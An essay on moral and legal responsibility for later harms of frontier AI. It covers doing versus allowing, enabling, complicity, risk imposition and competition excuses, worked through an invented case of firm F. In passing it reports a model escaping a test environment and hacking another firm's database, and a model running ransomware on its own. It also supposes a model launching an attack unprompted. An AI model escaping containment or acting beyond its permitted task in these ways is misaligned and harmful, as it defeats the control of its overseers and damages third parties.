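# Responsibility for Later Harms of Permitting Early Frontier AI Development

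## What does it mean to permit early AI capability growth, and what is responsibility?

Responsibility for the later harms of AI is a question in moral philosophy and law about people and institutions that act, or fail to act, well before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a government lets a company train a powerful model, investors fund the work, and suppliers sell the chips and data-centre space. Some time later, a stranger uses the model to do serious damage. Few would doubt that the stranger is responsible, but people dispute whether the earlier parties are responsible too, and in which of the word's several senses.

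The models in dispute are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) describe them as the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and expect them to have the most hazardous and unpredictable capabilities. A model stops being frontier AI when stronger ones appear, but it remains just as able to do harm.

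### From chips to release

Work on a frontier model starts with compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains that most developers rent compute through the cloud, in a market that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle dominate, and that a handful of firms such as Nvidia, Intel and Google make the chips. At this stage a chip maker can decline to sell, a cloud provider can decline to rent, and a government with the right laws can forbid or ration either transaction.

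Developers then train the model, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a vast array of numbers called weights or parameters. The weights begin more or less at random. A learning algorithm feeds the model a piece of text, compares the predicted next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this over much of the text on the internet. The resulting model can predict text and do little else. Further training makes it useful. People (or other models) supply examples of good answers, and the model attempts large numbers of mathematics and coding problems while the algorithm reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct solutions. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand or can simply read them off the weights, so developers discover them by testing the model, and sometimes only after release.

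The developer can stop a training run at any moment, and its cloud provider can cut off the machines. A government needs legal authority to do the same, and a way to know that the run is happening. Bengio and colleagues urged governments to build that capacity so that they could license the development of exceptionally capable systems and halt it if worrying capabilities appeared. Ramakrishnan, writing two years later, still calls advance regulation of this work "anemic", though he notes that the European Union regulates it more than the United States does.

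Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own company, can begin before the model is released and continue even if it never is. According to Ramakrishnan, its main purpose is to improve and automate AI research. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, so in practice the developer is often the only party able to restrict it. Harm is already possible at this stage, because a thief may copy the weights or the model may act outside the company. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked another firm's database.

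A developer that releases a model publicly chooses how much to hand over. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, suspend accounts, and retrain or withdraw the model, although determined users do get around such safeguards. Some developers release in stages. Anthropic first gave one powerful model to selected parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, and later to others.

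An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. Outside researchers gain a good deal because they can inspect the model's inner workings. But a person with modest technical skill can also remove the safeguards, and neither the developer nor the state can recall the copies. The state can punish misuse or block particular websites, but it cannot undo the publication. Theft of the weights gives whoever holds the stolen copy much the same abilities, though the developer did not choose to release them.

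The stages fit into a longer chain described in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which runs from development through diffusion, use and initial harm to wider impact. The paper's example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can hinder the use by making staff contact details harder to find, and the initial harm by training staff to spot the emails. If the criminal gets in anyway and steals weapon designs, false documents planted on the servers may limit what a hostile state learns from the theft. Some power to reduce the damage therefore remains after a model's release, though much of it lies with people who had no say in the training.

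### Permitting, funding, supplying and building

Permitting means having the power to stop or restrict an activity and not using it, whether by decision or by neglect. A state permits a training run if it reviews the run and lets it proceed, or if its legislature never considers the subject. The definition is unclear about what counts as "power", because a regulator without statutory authority cannot stop a run now, but the legislature could pass a law granting that authority. It seems natural to count both as parts of the state, in which case a state can permit a training run that none of its officials currently has authority to stop.

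Funding, supplying and building AI all require action, but a party may permit its development by doing nothing. Investors provide money, usually in exchange for shares, and need not choose which models the company trains. Suppliers provide something the developer uses directly, such as compute. Compute is dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmless or harmful purposes and looks the same either way. The chips that train a frontier model could have run weather forecasts instead. The builder chooses what to train, how thoroughly to test it and who gets access.

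Enabling means supplying or leaving available something that another agent then uses to cause harm. A developer enables misuse if it publishes model weights that a criminal downloads, or if it guards the weights badly and a criminal steals them. Some companies have more than one role. Ramakrishnan describes Google as a chip maker, a cloud provider and, through Google DeepMind, a developer of frontier models.

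### Four kinds of responsibility

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. As *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* recounts it, the captain can be called responsible or irresponsible, depending on the sense of the word.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. It doesn't require a mind. A storm can be responsible for a flood, to use an example from the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011). A person is blameworthy if they are an appropriate target of moral criticism for what they did or failed to do. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, and it varies between legal systems. People also use "responsibility" for a forward-looking duty to prevent a harm that has not happened or repair one that has. Someone who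 says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, means that it ought to help, not necessarily that it did anything wrong.

The same encyclopedia entry describes a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but blaming him seems inappropriate. Adding detail to the example shows the other senses of responsibility. Suppose the switch is in a tenant's kitchen, and gas has leaked from a pipe whose fitter skipped the pressure test. The tenant caused the explosion, but the fitter, not the tenant, is to blame. Many legal systems would make the fitter's employer pay for the neighbour's wall, even though the employer had trained and supervised him properly, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence at work. The fire service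 did nothing to cause the explosion, but it now has a duty to get people out and check the other flats.

Some philosophers think the purpose of blame is to influence future conduct. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom punishment or reward would influence. If AI is used to cause harm, his view might make a chip maker with a reputation to protect a better candidate for blame than a criminal nobody can find, because the chip maker is more likely to change its conduct in response. R. Jay Wallace objected that such accounts leave out the attitude central to blame, which is directed at a particular agent for a past wrong. Such accounts might also justify blaming someone known to be innocent when doing so would have good effects. Wallace's objection seems strong against accounts of blameworthiness, but it is weaker against using incentives to justify legal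 liability, since liability does not always imply blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The agent must have had adequate control over what she did, and she must have known what she was doing or, on most views, should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds much the same pair at the core of Hart's work on punishment and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

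One standard notion of control is the ability to have done otherwise. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the view that responsibility requires this ability. In his example, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something. Black, who wants it done, would make Jones do it if he wavered, but never needs to step in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics doubt that the example closes off every alternative. In an AI version, a minister might approve a training run for her own reasons, unaware that a court would have struck down any refusal. She had no effective power to stop the run, so strictly speaking she did not permit it. It is much less clear whether that frees her from criticism for approving it.

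The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show how responsibility depends on knowledge. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless the mistake was his own fault. If he knew what the button did, philosophers disagree about how closely his expectations must have matched the injury for him to be responsible for it. Zimmerman and Vargas require him to have believed that an event of that very kind might follow, while for Fischer and Tognazzini the more general belief that someone might get hurt is enough. This disagreement matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a government may well foresee that somebody will misuse a model without foreseeing the particular attack.

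Writers on responsibility commonly state the requirement in terms of what an agent could reasonably foresee, so it also covers people who should have known but did not. Holly Smith calls the act or omission by which such a person causes her own ignorance a "benighting act". For example, John might have thrown away the instruction booklet without reading it, or walked past the warning sign. A developer does something similar if it skips a test of a model's hacking ability because it would rather not know the result.

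Zimmerman turned this idea into an argument that threatens ordinary blame in general. If John is to blame for acting in ignorance only because he was to blame for throwing the booklet away, then he must have been aware when he threw it away that doing so was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he was not, we have to look for an even earlier fault, and many people will have none. Zimmerman's opponents deny that blame requires conscious awareness. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she was not thinking of the allergy at the time. Some opponents conclude that dormant beliefs are enough for blame, and others that the capacity to have known is enough. The choice between these views matters for institutions, where a warning may be in a file that nobody with authority has opened. What each party can know and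 control also changes between the first chip order and the eventual harm.

### The case of firm F

An invented case can illustrate these distinctions. State S permits firm F to train a frontier model. F uses chips from company C and data-centre capacity from company P. Two years later a criminal uses a copy of the model in an attack that costs $20 billion. F has assets of $5 billion. At the time of training, the chance of such an attack was 1 in 200.

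When the model was trained, the attack had a 1 in 200 chance of happening and would cause a $20 billion loss, so its expected cost was $100 million. If the attack never happens, the people who approved, supplied and built the model are responsible only for the risk of it. If it does happen, the loss is four times what F owns, and $15 billion would remain uncovered even if F gave up every asset.

The 1 in 200 chance is stipulated, and no real government or company would have so exact a figure. The existence of the risk doesn't settle whether S, F, C or P knew of it or would have found it by looking, and the answer may differ for each of them. The case also leaves open whether F published the weights or someone stole them.

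### How long "early" lasts

Two years is a long time at the recent pace of AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. In METR's original series, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would double six times between F's training run and the attack, and frontier models would then complete tasks 64 times as long. If a legislature needed one year to pass a rule, the length would double three times between the first draft and the vote, for example from one hour of human work to eight.

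The pace may have risen since then. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported its findings. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own development work, though that share is very uncertain. If this is right, internal deployment is a source of capability growth at the stage when outsiders can see it least. Outsiders also have limited ways to check the estimate, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

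There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on any of these numbers. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that AI performance on real research work lags well behind performance on benchmarks. He reports that the length of task that models at OpenAI complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

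In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its employees judged none of the results useful.

Even if the sceptics are right and the doubling time in real work is eight months instead of four, task length would grow eightfold in the two years between F's training run and the attack. A government that wants to act before a particular capability arrives may have only months to do so, and the capability could arrive while the law is still in committee.

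## Is it wrong to allow or enable a harm that someone else causes?

Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to let them come to harm. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* gives the example of a driver who can save five people from drowning only by running over someone who is lying in the road with a broken leg. It seems wrong to drive on, even though more people will die if the driver stops. The usual explanation is that the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. In the invented case, the criminal plainly did the harm. If firm F, chip maker C, data-centre company P and state S only allowed it, they may have needed much less reason to act as they did.

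James Rachels questioned the distinction in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Warren Quinn's reply that the distinction concerns justification more than blame. Killing someone requires a stronger reason than letting them die, but without an adequate reason the two may be equally bad. Similarly, the police need less of a reason than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. If Quinn is right, a party that merely allowed the attack, but did so without good reason, may still be seriously to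 blame.

### Three accounts of doing and allowing

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's place in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or by failing to step in. Foot called removing a barrier "enabling", a narrower use of the word than the ordinary one, which also covers supplying the tools for a crime.

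On this account S only allowed the attack, because it failed to stop a sequence that the criminal started. The companies are harder to classify. One could say that the criminal's lack of skill was a barrier and that F's model removed it, so F enabled the harm and therefore allowed it. C and P removed a barrier only for F. If the criminal had rented P's machines to run the attack, P would have kept the attack going and, for Foot, would have done harm, though it might have the excuse of not knowing.

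Frances Kamm identifies two features of letting someone die that can make it easier to justify than killing. The victim loses only what he would have had through the agent's help, and the alternative to letting him die is to interfere with the agent. The companies' conduct lacks the first feature. The victims' $20 billion did not depend on help from F, C or P, and they would have kept it if the three had done nothing (assuming nobody else would have built the same model). So Kamm's test gives little support to a claim by the companies that they merely let the harm happen, though it doesn't follow that they did the harm themselves. S's conduct fits the first feature better, because its citizens lost a protection that only S could have given them. But a state seems to have a weaker complaint about interference than a private person does, since it collects taxes partly to protect people.

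To distinguish doing harm from allowing it, Fiona Woollard builds on Foot's account and asks whether a complete chain of "substantial facts" runs from the agent's behaviour to something that belongs to the victim. A rolling rock is a substantial fact, but the absence of a barrier to stop it is normally just a background condition, unless the barrier belonged to the victim. Woollard argues that our bodies and belongings are really ours only if other people aren't allowed to intrude on them and we needn't constantly use them for other people's sake. We therefore need both a rule against doing harm and some freedom to allow it.

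Woollard's test treats two versions of F differently. If F published the weights, the upload, the download and the running of the copy are all events that could form a chain to the victims. If a thief got in because F had not secured its server, F's contribution was an absence of security, and F seems merely to have allowed the harm. But C's delivery of chips and the power company's delivery of electricity were also events. Unless the criminal's choice interrupts the chain, the test may count them all as doing harm. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, raises nearly the opposite worry, that her account seems unable to cover some clear cases of doing harm.

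### Enabling as a category of its own

Philosophers disagree most about people who remove a protection. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to have killed the jumper. But suppose an accountant is about to mistakenly give away a tenth of a client's income to save people in a poor village, and the client phones to cancel the payment. The client seems only to have let the villagers die.

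Jeff McMahan, who devised both examples, distinguishes them by who provided the protection, whether it needs anything more from that person, and whether it is already working. Suppose S had banned large training runs and repealed the ban before F began one. S had provided the protection and would have had to keep enforcing it, so McMahan would presumably class the repeal as allowing harm. An outsider who broke into F and removed its safeguards would be more like the enemy with the net.

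Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put enabling in a third category. An enabler does something relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process links the act to the harm. They think morality can demand greater sacrifices to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater sacrifices to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. The attack in the invented case had an expected cost of $100 million, so if only the expected loss mattered, any of the parties should have been willing to spend up to that much on a safeguard certain to prevent it. On Barry and Øverland's view, a party that would otherwise enable the attack should be willing to spend more than a party that would merely allow it, though their ordering doesn't determine how much more. Enabling still seems the most natural description of what F, C and P did, since they did more than stand by but didn't attack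 anyone themselves.

Someone who enables a harm may also acquire a stronger duty to prevent it. In one example from this literature, a woman who poisoned a teapot in the morning can either warn the man who drinks from it each afternoon or save five strangers from drowning. Jason Hanna thinks that she must warn him, although an ordinary bystander should save the five. Likewise, if F can still withdraw a model that it has put into criminals' hands, it seems to have a stronger duty to act than a company that had nothing to do with the model.

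### When a later agent steps in

None of these accounts settles what difference the criminal's own choice makes. The best-known answer comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law*. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they based legal causation on ordinary judgments about which of the factors necessary for an event count as its causes. A fire needs oxygen, but we say that the arsonist caused it. On their view, someone's later act normally breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed, and whatever came before it counts as background rather than as a cause.

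*Doing, Allowing, and the State* gives an example in which I accidentally trip a traveller at the airport, she misses her flight, and someone murders her while she waits for the next one. She would have lived if I hadn't tripped her, but nobody would say that I killed her. The murderer could have chosen otherwise, so he is responsible for her death and I am not. If the same reasoning applies to F, training the model was only part of the background to the attack.

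The rule has exceptions, several of which follow from its wording. A person acting under threat does not act freely, and a deceived person is not informed, so neither person's act breaks the chain of causation. Someone who encourages a crime or deliberately supplies the means for it also shares responsibility as an accomplice, even if the criminal acts freely.

The most important exception for AI covers people who had a duty to guard against the very act that occurred. A night watchman who leaves the back door unlocked can't excuse himself by saying that the burglar chose freely to walk in, because the owner hired him to keep burglars out. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, lists this duty among the factors courts consider, along with how unreasonable the later act was and whether it could have been expected.

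The exception probably covers F, at least if developers have a duty to protect dangerous weights from thieves. It covers S more clearly, since protecting people from criminals is a basic duty of any state. C's duty to guard against what strangers might do with its customer's product is much less obvious. P might have had a duty to watch for crimes on its own machines, but the attack need not have used them. The exception makes Hart and Honoré's rule less useful, because we have to know who had which duties before we can say whether the causal chain broke.

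The philosopher Joel Feinberg doubted that free choices have any special power to break the link between earlier actions and a later harm. People's free choices are often predictable, and the more predictable a choice is, the odder it seems to treat it as breaking that link. If a firm publishes a tool that is very useful for fraud, it can be nearly certain that someone will freely choose to commit fraud with it.

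### When the later agent is an AI system

Suppose nobody ordered the attack and F's model launched it while doing some other task. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, study AI agents that break into computer systems, either to test them or to attack them. They argue that people could usually identify who was responsible for the use of older tools, but that responsibility for AI agents is spread across the user, the company that made the model, the developers who built software around it and others. They also describe what they call the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, in July 2026. A person may still have started such a system, in which case that person is the later agent and the model is more like a tool.

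If nobody did, the model's act probably could not break the chain. The model may have planned the attack and had all the relevant information, but people disagree about whether any AI system acts freely in Hart and Honoré's sense. The rule also loses much of its point. A murderer's choice relieves earlier parties because the murderer can bear the responsibility himself. If an AI system can't bear any, treating its act as a break would leave nobody responsible for a $20 billion loss. Nobody is responsible for a loss caused by a storm, but F made this system and chose where to run it. Even if AI systems do become responsible agents, F would presumably have a duty to stop its own model from attacking people, so the exception for duties would apply.

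The distinction between doing and allowing is also harder to apply to machines. Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons against doing harm that rest on the victim's status still apply. Reasons that rest on the agent's own point of view may not apply, because a machine may not have one. Woollard thinks the answer for designers and users depends partly on norms and conventions that society hasn't yet established. Whether a machine or a human criminal causes the harm matters less for C and P than for F, because F's free decision to train and run the model comes between them and the harm in either case.

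### Complicity

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else carries out. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, give the fullest account of how to assess it. They drew partly on experience of emergency medicine in conflict zones, where aid workers can end up helping the people who cause the suffering. In their précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they distinguish complicity from two other kinds of involvement. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because they are all principals. Someone whose involvement could have had no causal effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, is less than complicit.

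An accomplice need not want the wrong to happen. Lepora and Goodin think it is enough to contribute knowingly. How blameworthy the contribution is then depends on four factors:

- **Badness of the wrong.** This means how bad the act was, not how blameworthy the person who did it was. If Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a stranger, Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.
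- **Responsibility for the contribution.** The accomplice must have acted voluntarily. She must have known, or been able and obliged to find out, that her act could contribute to what the other person did. The same goes for knowing that what he did was wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, she isn't responsible.
- **Size of the contribution.** A contribution counts for more the closer it is to the harm, and it also matters how often the agent made it and whether she could have reversed it.
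- **Shared purpose.** Knowing about the wrong is enough for complicity, but approving of it and sharing the wrongdoer's aims makes the accomplice worse.

The book states the relation generally, as a function of these four factors. A blog post, *What is complicity?*, reports it as an equation in which blame equals responsibility times badness times contribution, plus responsibility times shared purpose. The equation agrees with the book that blame is zero whenever responsibility is zero. But it also assigns blame to anyone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose, even if they contributed nothing, whereas Lepora and Goodin say that such a person isn't complicit at all. The equation therefore makes sense only for people who have made at least a potential contribution.

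With that caveat, we can apply it to F and C, using invented scores. Suppose F published the weights after skipping a test of the model's hacking ability, and C sold the chips without asking about F's safety practices. Badness and shared purpose are scored from 0 to 10, and the other two factors from 0 to 1.

| | F | C |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the attack | 10 | 10 |
| Responsibility | 0.8 | 0.2 |
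| Contribution | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shared purpose | 0 | 0 |
| Blame | 4.0 | 0.2 |

F's blame score is twenty times C's. If C had read a credible report that F released dangerous models untested, and had sold the chips anyway, its responsibility and blame scores might both rise to 0.8, making its blame a fifth of F's. If C's managers had also wanted the attack to happen, with a shared purpose score of 5, C's blame score would be 4.8, higher than F's, even though C sold no more chips. The equation is therefore very sensitive to what people knew and wanted, which outsiders find hard to establish. It is just as sensitive to the contribution score, which there is no agreed way to measure for a party several steps from the harm.

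A high score doesn't settle whether F should have trained the model. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity is always wrong in one respect but may be the right choice overall if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) takes the stricter view that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. He also thinks an accomplice must have done something that contributed. That would cover a state that issued F a licence, but apparently not one whose legislature never discussed AI.

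### Can governments rely on the distinction?

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that a state can't escape criticism by never discussing an issue, because the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't work for governments. They assume for the sake of argument a disputed finding that each execution prevents about 18 murders. They then imagine officials choosing between two packages of policies against murder, identical except that one includes the death penalty. Some package will be in force whatever the officials do, so choosing the one without executions, or just leaving the old law in place, is as much a decision as choosing the other, and on the assumed figure more people die as a result.

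They think the same holds whenever a government regulates how people treat each other. If a court refuses to rule for a homeowner against a polluting factory, it has given the factory a right to pollute. Officials can't excuse themselves by saying that they don't intend the deaths or can't name the victims. A government that rejects a drug-safety rule doesn't intend anyone to die either, but we still hold it responsible for the deaths. By this reasoning, S already had an AI policy, which was to let F train whatever it liked.

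*Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that Sunstein and Vermeule have attacked the wrong distinction. If a driver has strayed on to the pavement and fails to turn the wheel away from a pedestrian, he kills her, even though he omitted to act. So we can't tell whether the state did a harm just from whether it was active. The state also doesn't do harm merely because fewer people would have died under another policy. The five swimmers would have lived if the driver going to rescue them had run over the man in the road, but he didn't kill them by refusing to do so. The paper adds that failing to prohibit something is different from authorising it, especially when the state holds back out of respect for people's rights.

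In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee agrees that governments can't help but act and that the distinction between doing and allowing survives, but he doubts that this distinction absolves the state. In one of his examples, a prison guard tells Sophie that he will free five children if she shoots another prisoner. If the children are strangers, perhaps she must refuse. If they are her own, refusing also breaches a duty, and it is no longer clear that she should refuse merely because accepting would mean killing. Lee thinks a state likewise has duties to protect its people.

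Lee also thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. The United States repealed its federal speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the following decade to the repeal, but it would be odd to say the government killed those people. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the argument would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

These are good objections, but they don't help S very much. They mostly explain why a state need not harm some people to save others, and S could have stopped a training run without killing anyone, at some financial cost to F. The best case for S's restraint may come from Matthew Hanser, who argues that preventing someone from being saved is a separate kind of conduct, and is worse than merely allowing harm when the resources needed for the rescue belong to someone else. If F's model would have led to a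 cure for some disease, a ban would have stopped F from using its own resources to save patients. How much weight that deserves depends on how likely the benefits were.

S also forbids its citizens to defend themselves by breaking into F's data centre and switching off the machines. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* accepts that a person who ties your hands is complicit when an attacker breaks your legs, but argues that the state is different because it limits self-defence fairly and for everyone's security. That argument seems weaker if S never checks what F is doing, because people give up the right to protect themselves partly on the understanding that the state will protect them, an idea that goes back to Hobbes. S can seriously wrong its citizens in this way, but the paper is probably right that failing in a special duty to protect people is not as bad as attacking them oneself.

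### Risk without harm

At the time of training, there was a 199 in 200 chance that the attack would never happen. If F could do wrong only by contributing to an actual attack, then it very probably did no wrong, and it would take two years to find out. But most people would say that a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger, even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never learns of it. Claire Finkelstein explains this by treating exposure to risk as a harm in itself. John Oberdiek argues that the risk reduces the person's autonomy by closing off safe options they would otherwise have had. A sceptic can reply that the stranger lost nothing, and that the man behaved appallingly but gave the stranger in particular no grounds for complaint.

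If imposing a risk can itself be wrong, F can less easily use the criminal's free choice as an excuse. That choice comes between F's release of the weights and the attack, but the release raises the risk immediately. Similarly, a landlord who hands out copies of his tenants' keys makes the tenants less safe at once, even if no burglar ever comes.

The difficulty is that everyone imposes risks on everyone else, for instance by driving. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we ought to do as little as possible, because almost anything we do will lead to some harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh answers that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act raises somebody's risk, as judged beforehand. A trip to the shops may change who gets hurt in 2090 without making anyone's prospects worse today. Releasing a model that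 is good at hacking makes people's prospects worse in at least one respect, so her answer does not excuse F.

When a risk does make someone's prospects worse, fairness is one way to judge whether exposing them to it wrongs them. According to *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, a state may expose people to some risk without wronging them if it does so fairly and for an essential benefit that they all share. A similar argument applies to drivers, because most of the people they endanger also use the roads. The argument is weaker for F if its shareholders take most of the gain while strangers bear the risk.

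It also matters whether we consider the risk to each person or the total risk. Suppose S has 50 million people and the attack would cost 10,000 of them $2 million each. Beforehand, each citizen has a one in a million chance of losing that sum, an expected loss of $2. Many people would accept such a risk for a useful product. But together these risks add up to the same $100 million expected loss as before, and F took that risk on other people's behalf without asking them. If only individuals can have complaints, F's conduct is fairly easy to excuse, but if the total matters too, F had a lot to justify when it released the model.

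## Do benefits, competition or "someone else would have built it" excuse the choice?

F's managers might defend their decision by arguing that somebody else would have built a similar model, that F had to keep up with its competitors, or that the model did more good than harm. Philosophers distinguish justifications from excuses. A surgeon is justified in cutting a patient open when operating is the right thing to do. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney because a colleague falsified the scan did the wrong thing but has an excuse. The managers' arguments are mainly attempts at justification, though an argument that fails to justify the decision may still lessen the blame for it.

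### If F hadn't built it, somebody else would have

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the best-known case of this kind in 1973. George, a chemist with poor health and a young family, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. By accepting, George would support his family and probably slow the research.

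If consequences are all that matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams objected that the answer can't be that obvious. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as just one more preference to weigh against everyone else's.

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side two years later in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". According to Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021), he held that an action that makes no difference isn't wrong, but thought such actions were rarer than people suppose because people overlook side effects. One such effect is what he called a spiral, in which a political party that loses a few votes looks hopeless and therefore loses more. Glover also considered the danger that people who believed the "no difference" argument would use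 it to rationalise terrible behaviour. That danger seems real for AI. F and its rival can each cite the other's plans, and both may be right about the other, although neither model would exist if both firms had refused.

A more important difference between F and George is that F's building a model doesn't stop a rival from building another, whereas George keeps the other chemist out by taking the laboratory's only job.

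Suppose that if F abstains, there is a 90% chance that a less careful rival will build a model, and that model would carry a 1 in 100 chance of the $20 billion attack. F's model carries a 1 in 200 chance, as before.

| What happens | Chance of an attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| F abstains | 0.9% | $180 million |
| F builds and the rival gives up | 0.5% | $100 million |
| F builds and the rival's plans don't change | about 1.4% | $280 million |
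| F builds and the rival rushes, doubling its own risk | about 2.3% | $460 million |

Building lowers the risk only if it makes the rival give up. If the chance of that is d, the expected loss when F builds is $100 million plus (1 − d) times $180 million. This is less than $180 million only if d is above about 56%. If the rival would respond to F's entry by either giving up or rushing, d would have to be above about 78%.

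In practice, AI developers rarely seem to displace one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that if one company had not built a given model, another would soon have built something similar. It is also evidence that several companies keep building at once, and in that situation an additional developer, even a careful one, adds to the risk.

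Amodei (2026) makes a better argument than displacement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he claims that a careful company can make its competitors safer. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it could leave the world with less risk from AI than if Anthropic didn't exist.

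This is hard to achieve with a single rival. F adds $100 million of expected loss, and to offset this, its example would have to cut the rival's risk from 1% to about 0.44%, making the rival safer than F itself. If there are ten such rivals, with a combined expected loss of $1.8 billion, F needs to cut each one's risk by only about 6%, from 1% to 0.94%. The argument therefore gets stronger as the number of developers grows, but F also does more harm by speeding them up. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company.

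If F did lower the overall risk, it has a good justification for entering the market. If it didn't, the fact that others would have done the same is a poor excuse. A hired killer can't defend himself by showing that his client had a second killer waiting. F is much less to blame than the killer, but that is because it didn't intend any harm, not because it had a rival.

### Should worried people take the jobs?

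An engineer deciding whether to work at F is in much the same position as George, since only one person gets each job. Some years ago the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. Its *Anonymous advice* prints the eleven replies, and the respondents disagree sharply.

One adviser observed that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. The adviser thought the benefit of having someone worried about AI in an influential position would be much larger than that, but added that the argument doesn't cover big labs or funders. Another thought the field so small and talent so concentrated that individual top researchers account for large amounts of progress, and called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed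 up AI on the grounds that friendly companies ought to get there first. A third thought that there was no plan for preventing AI from destroying the world, and that nobody should publish capability advances or make the industry look profitable to newcomers. A fourth thought the kind of work mattered, because making large models cheaper to train could bring dangerous systems closer, while most student projects have little effect.

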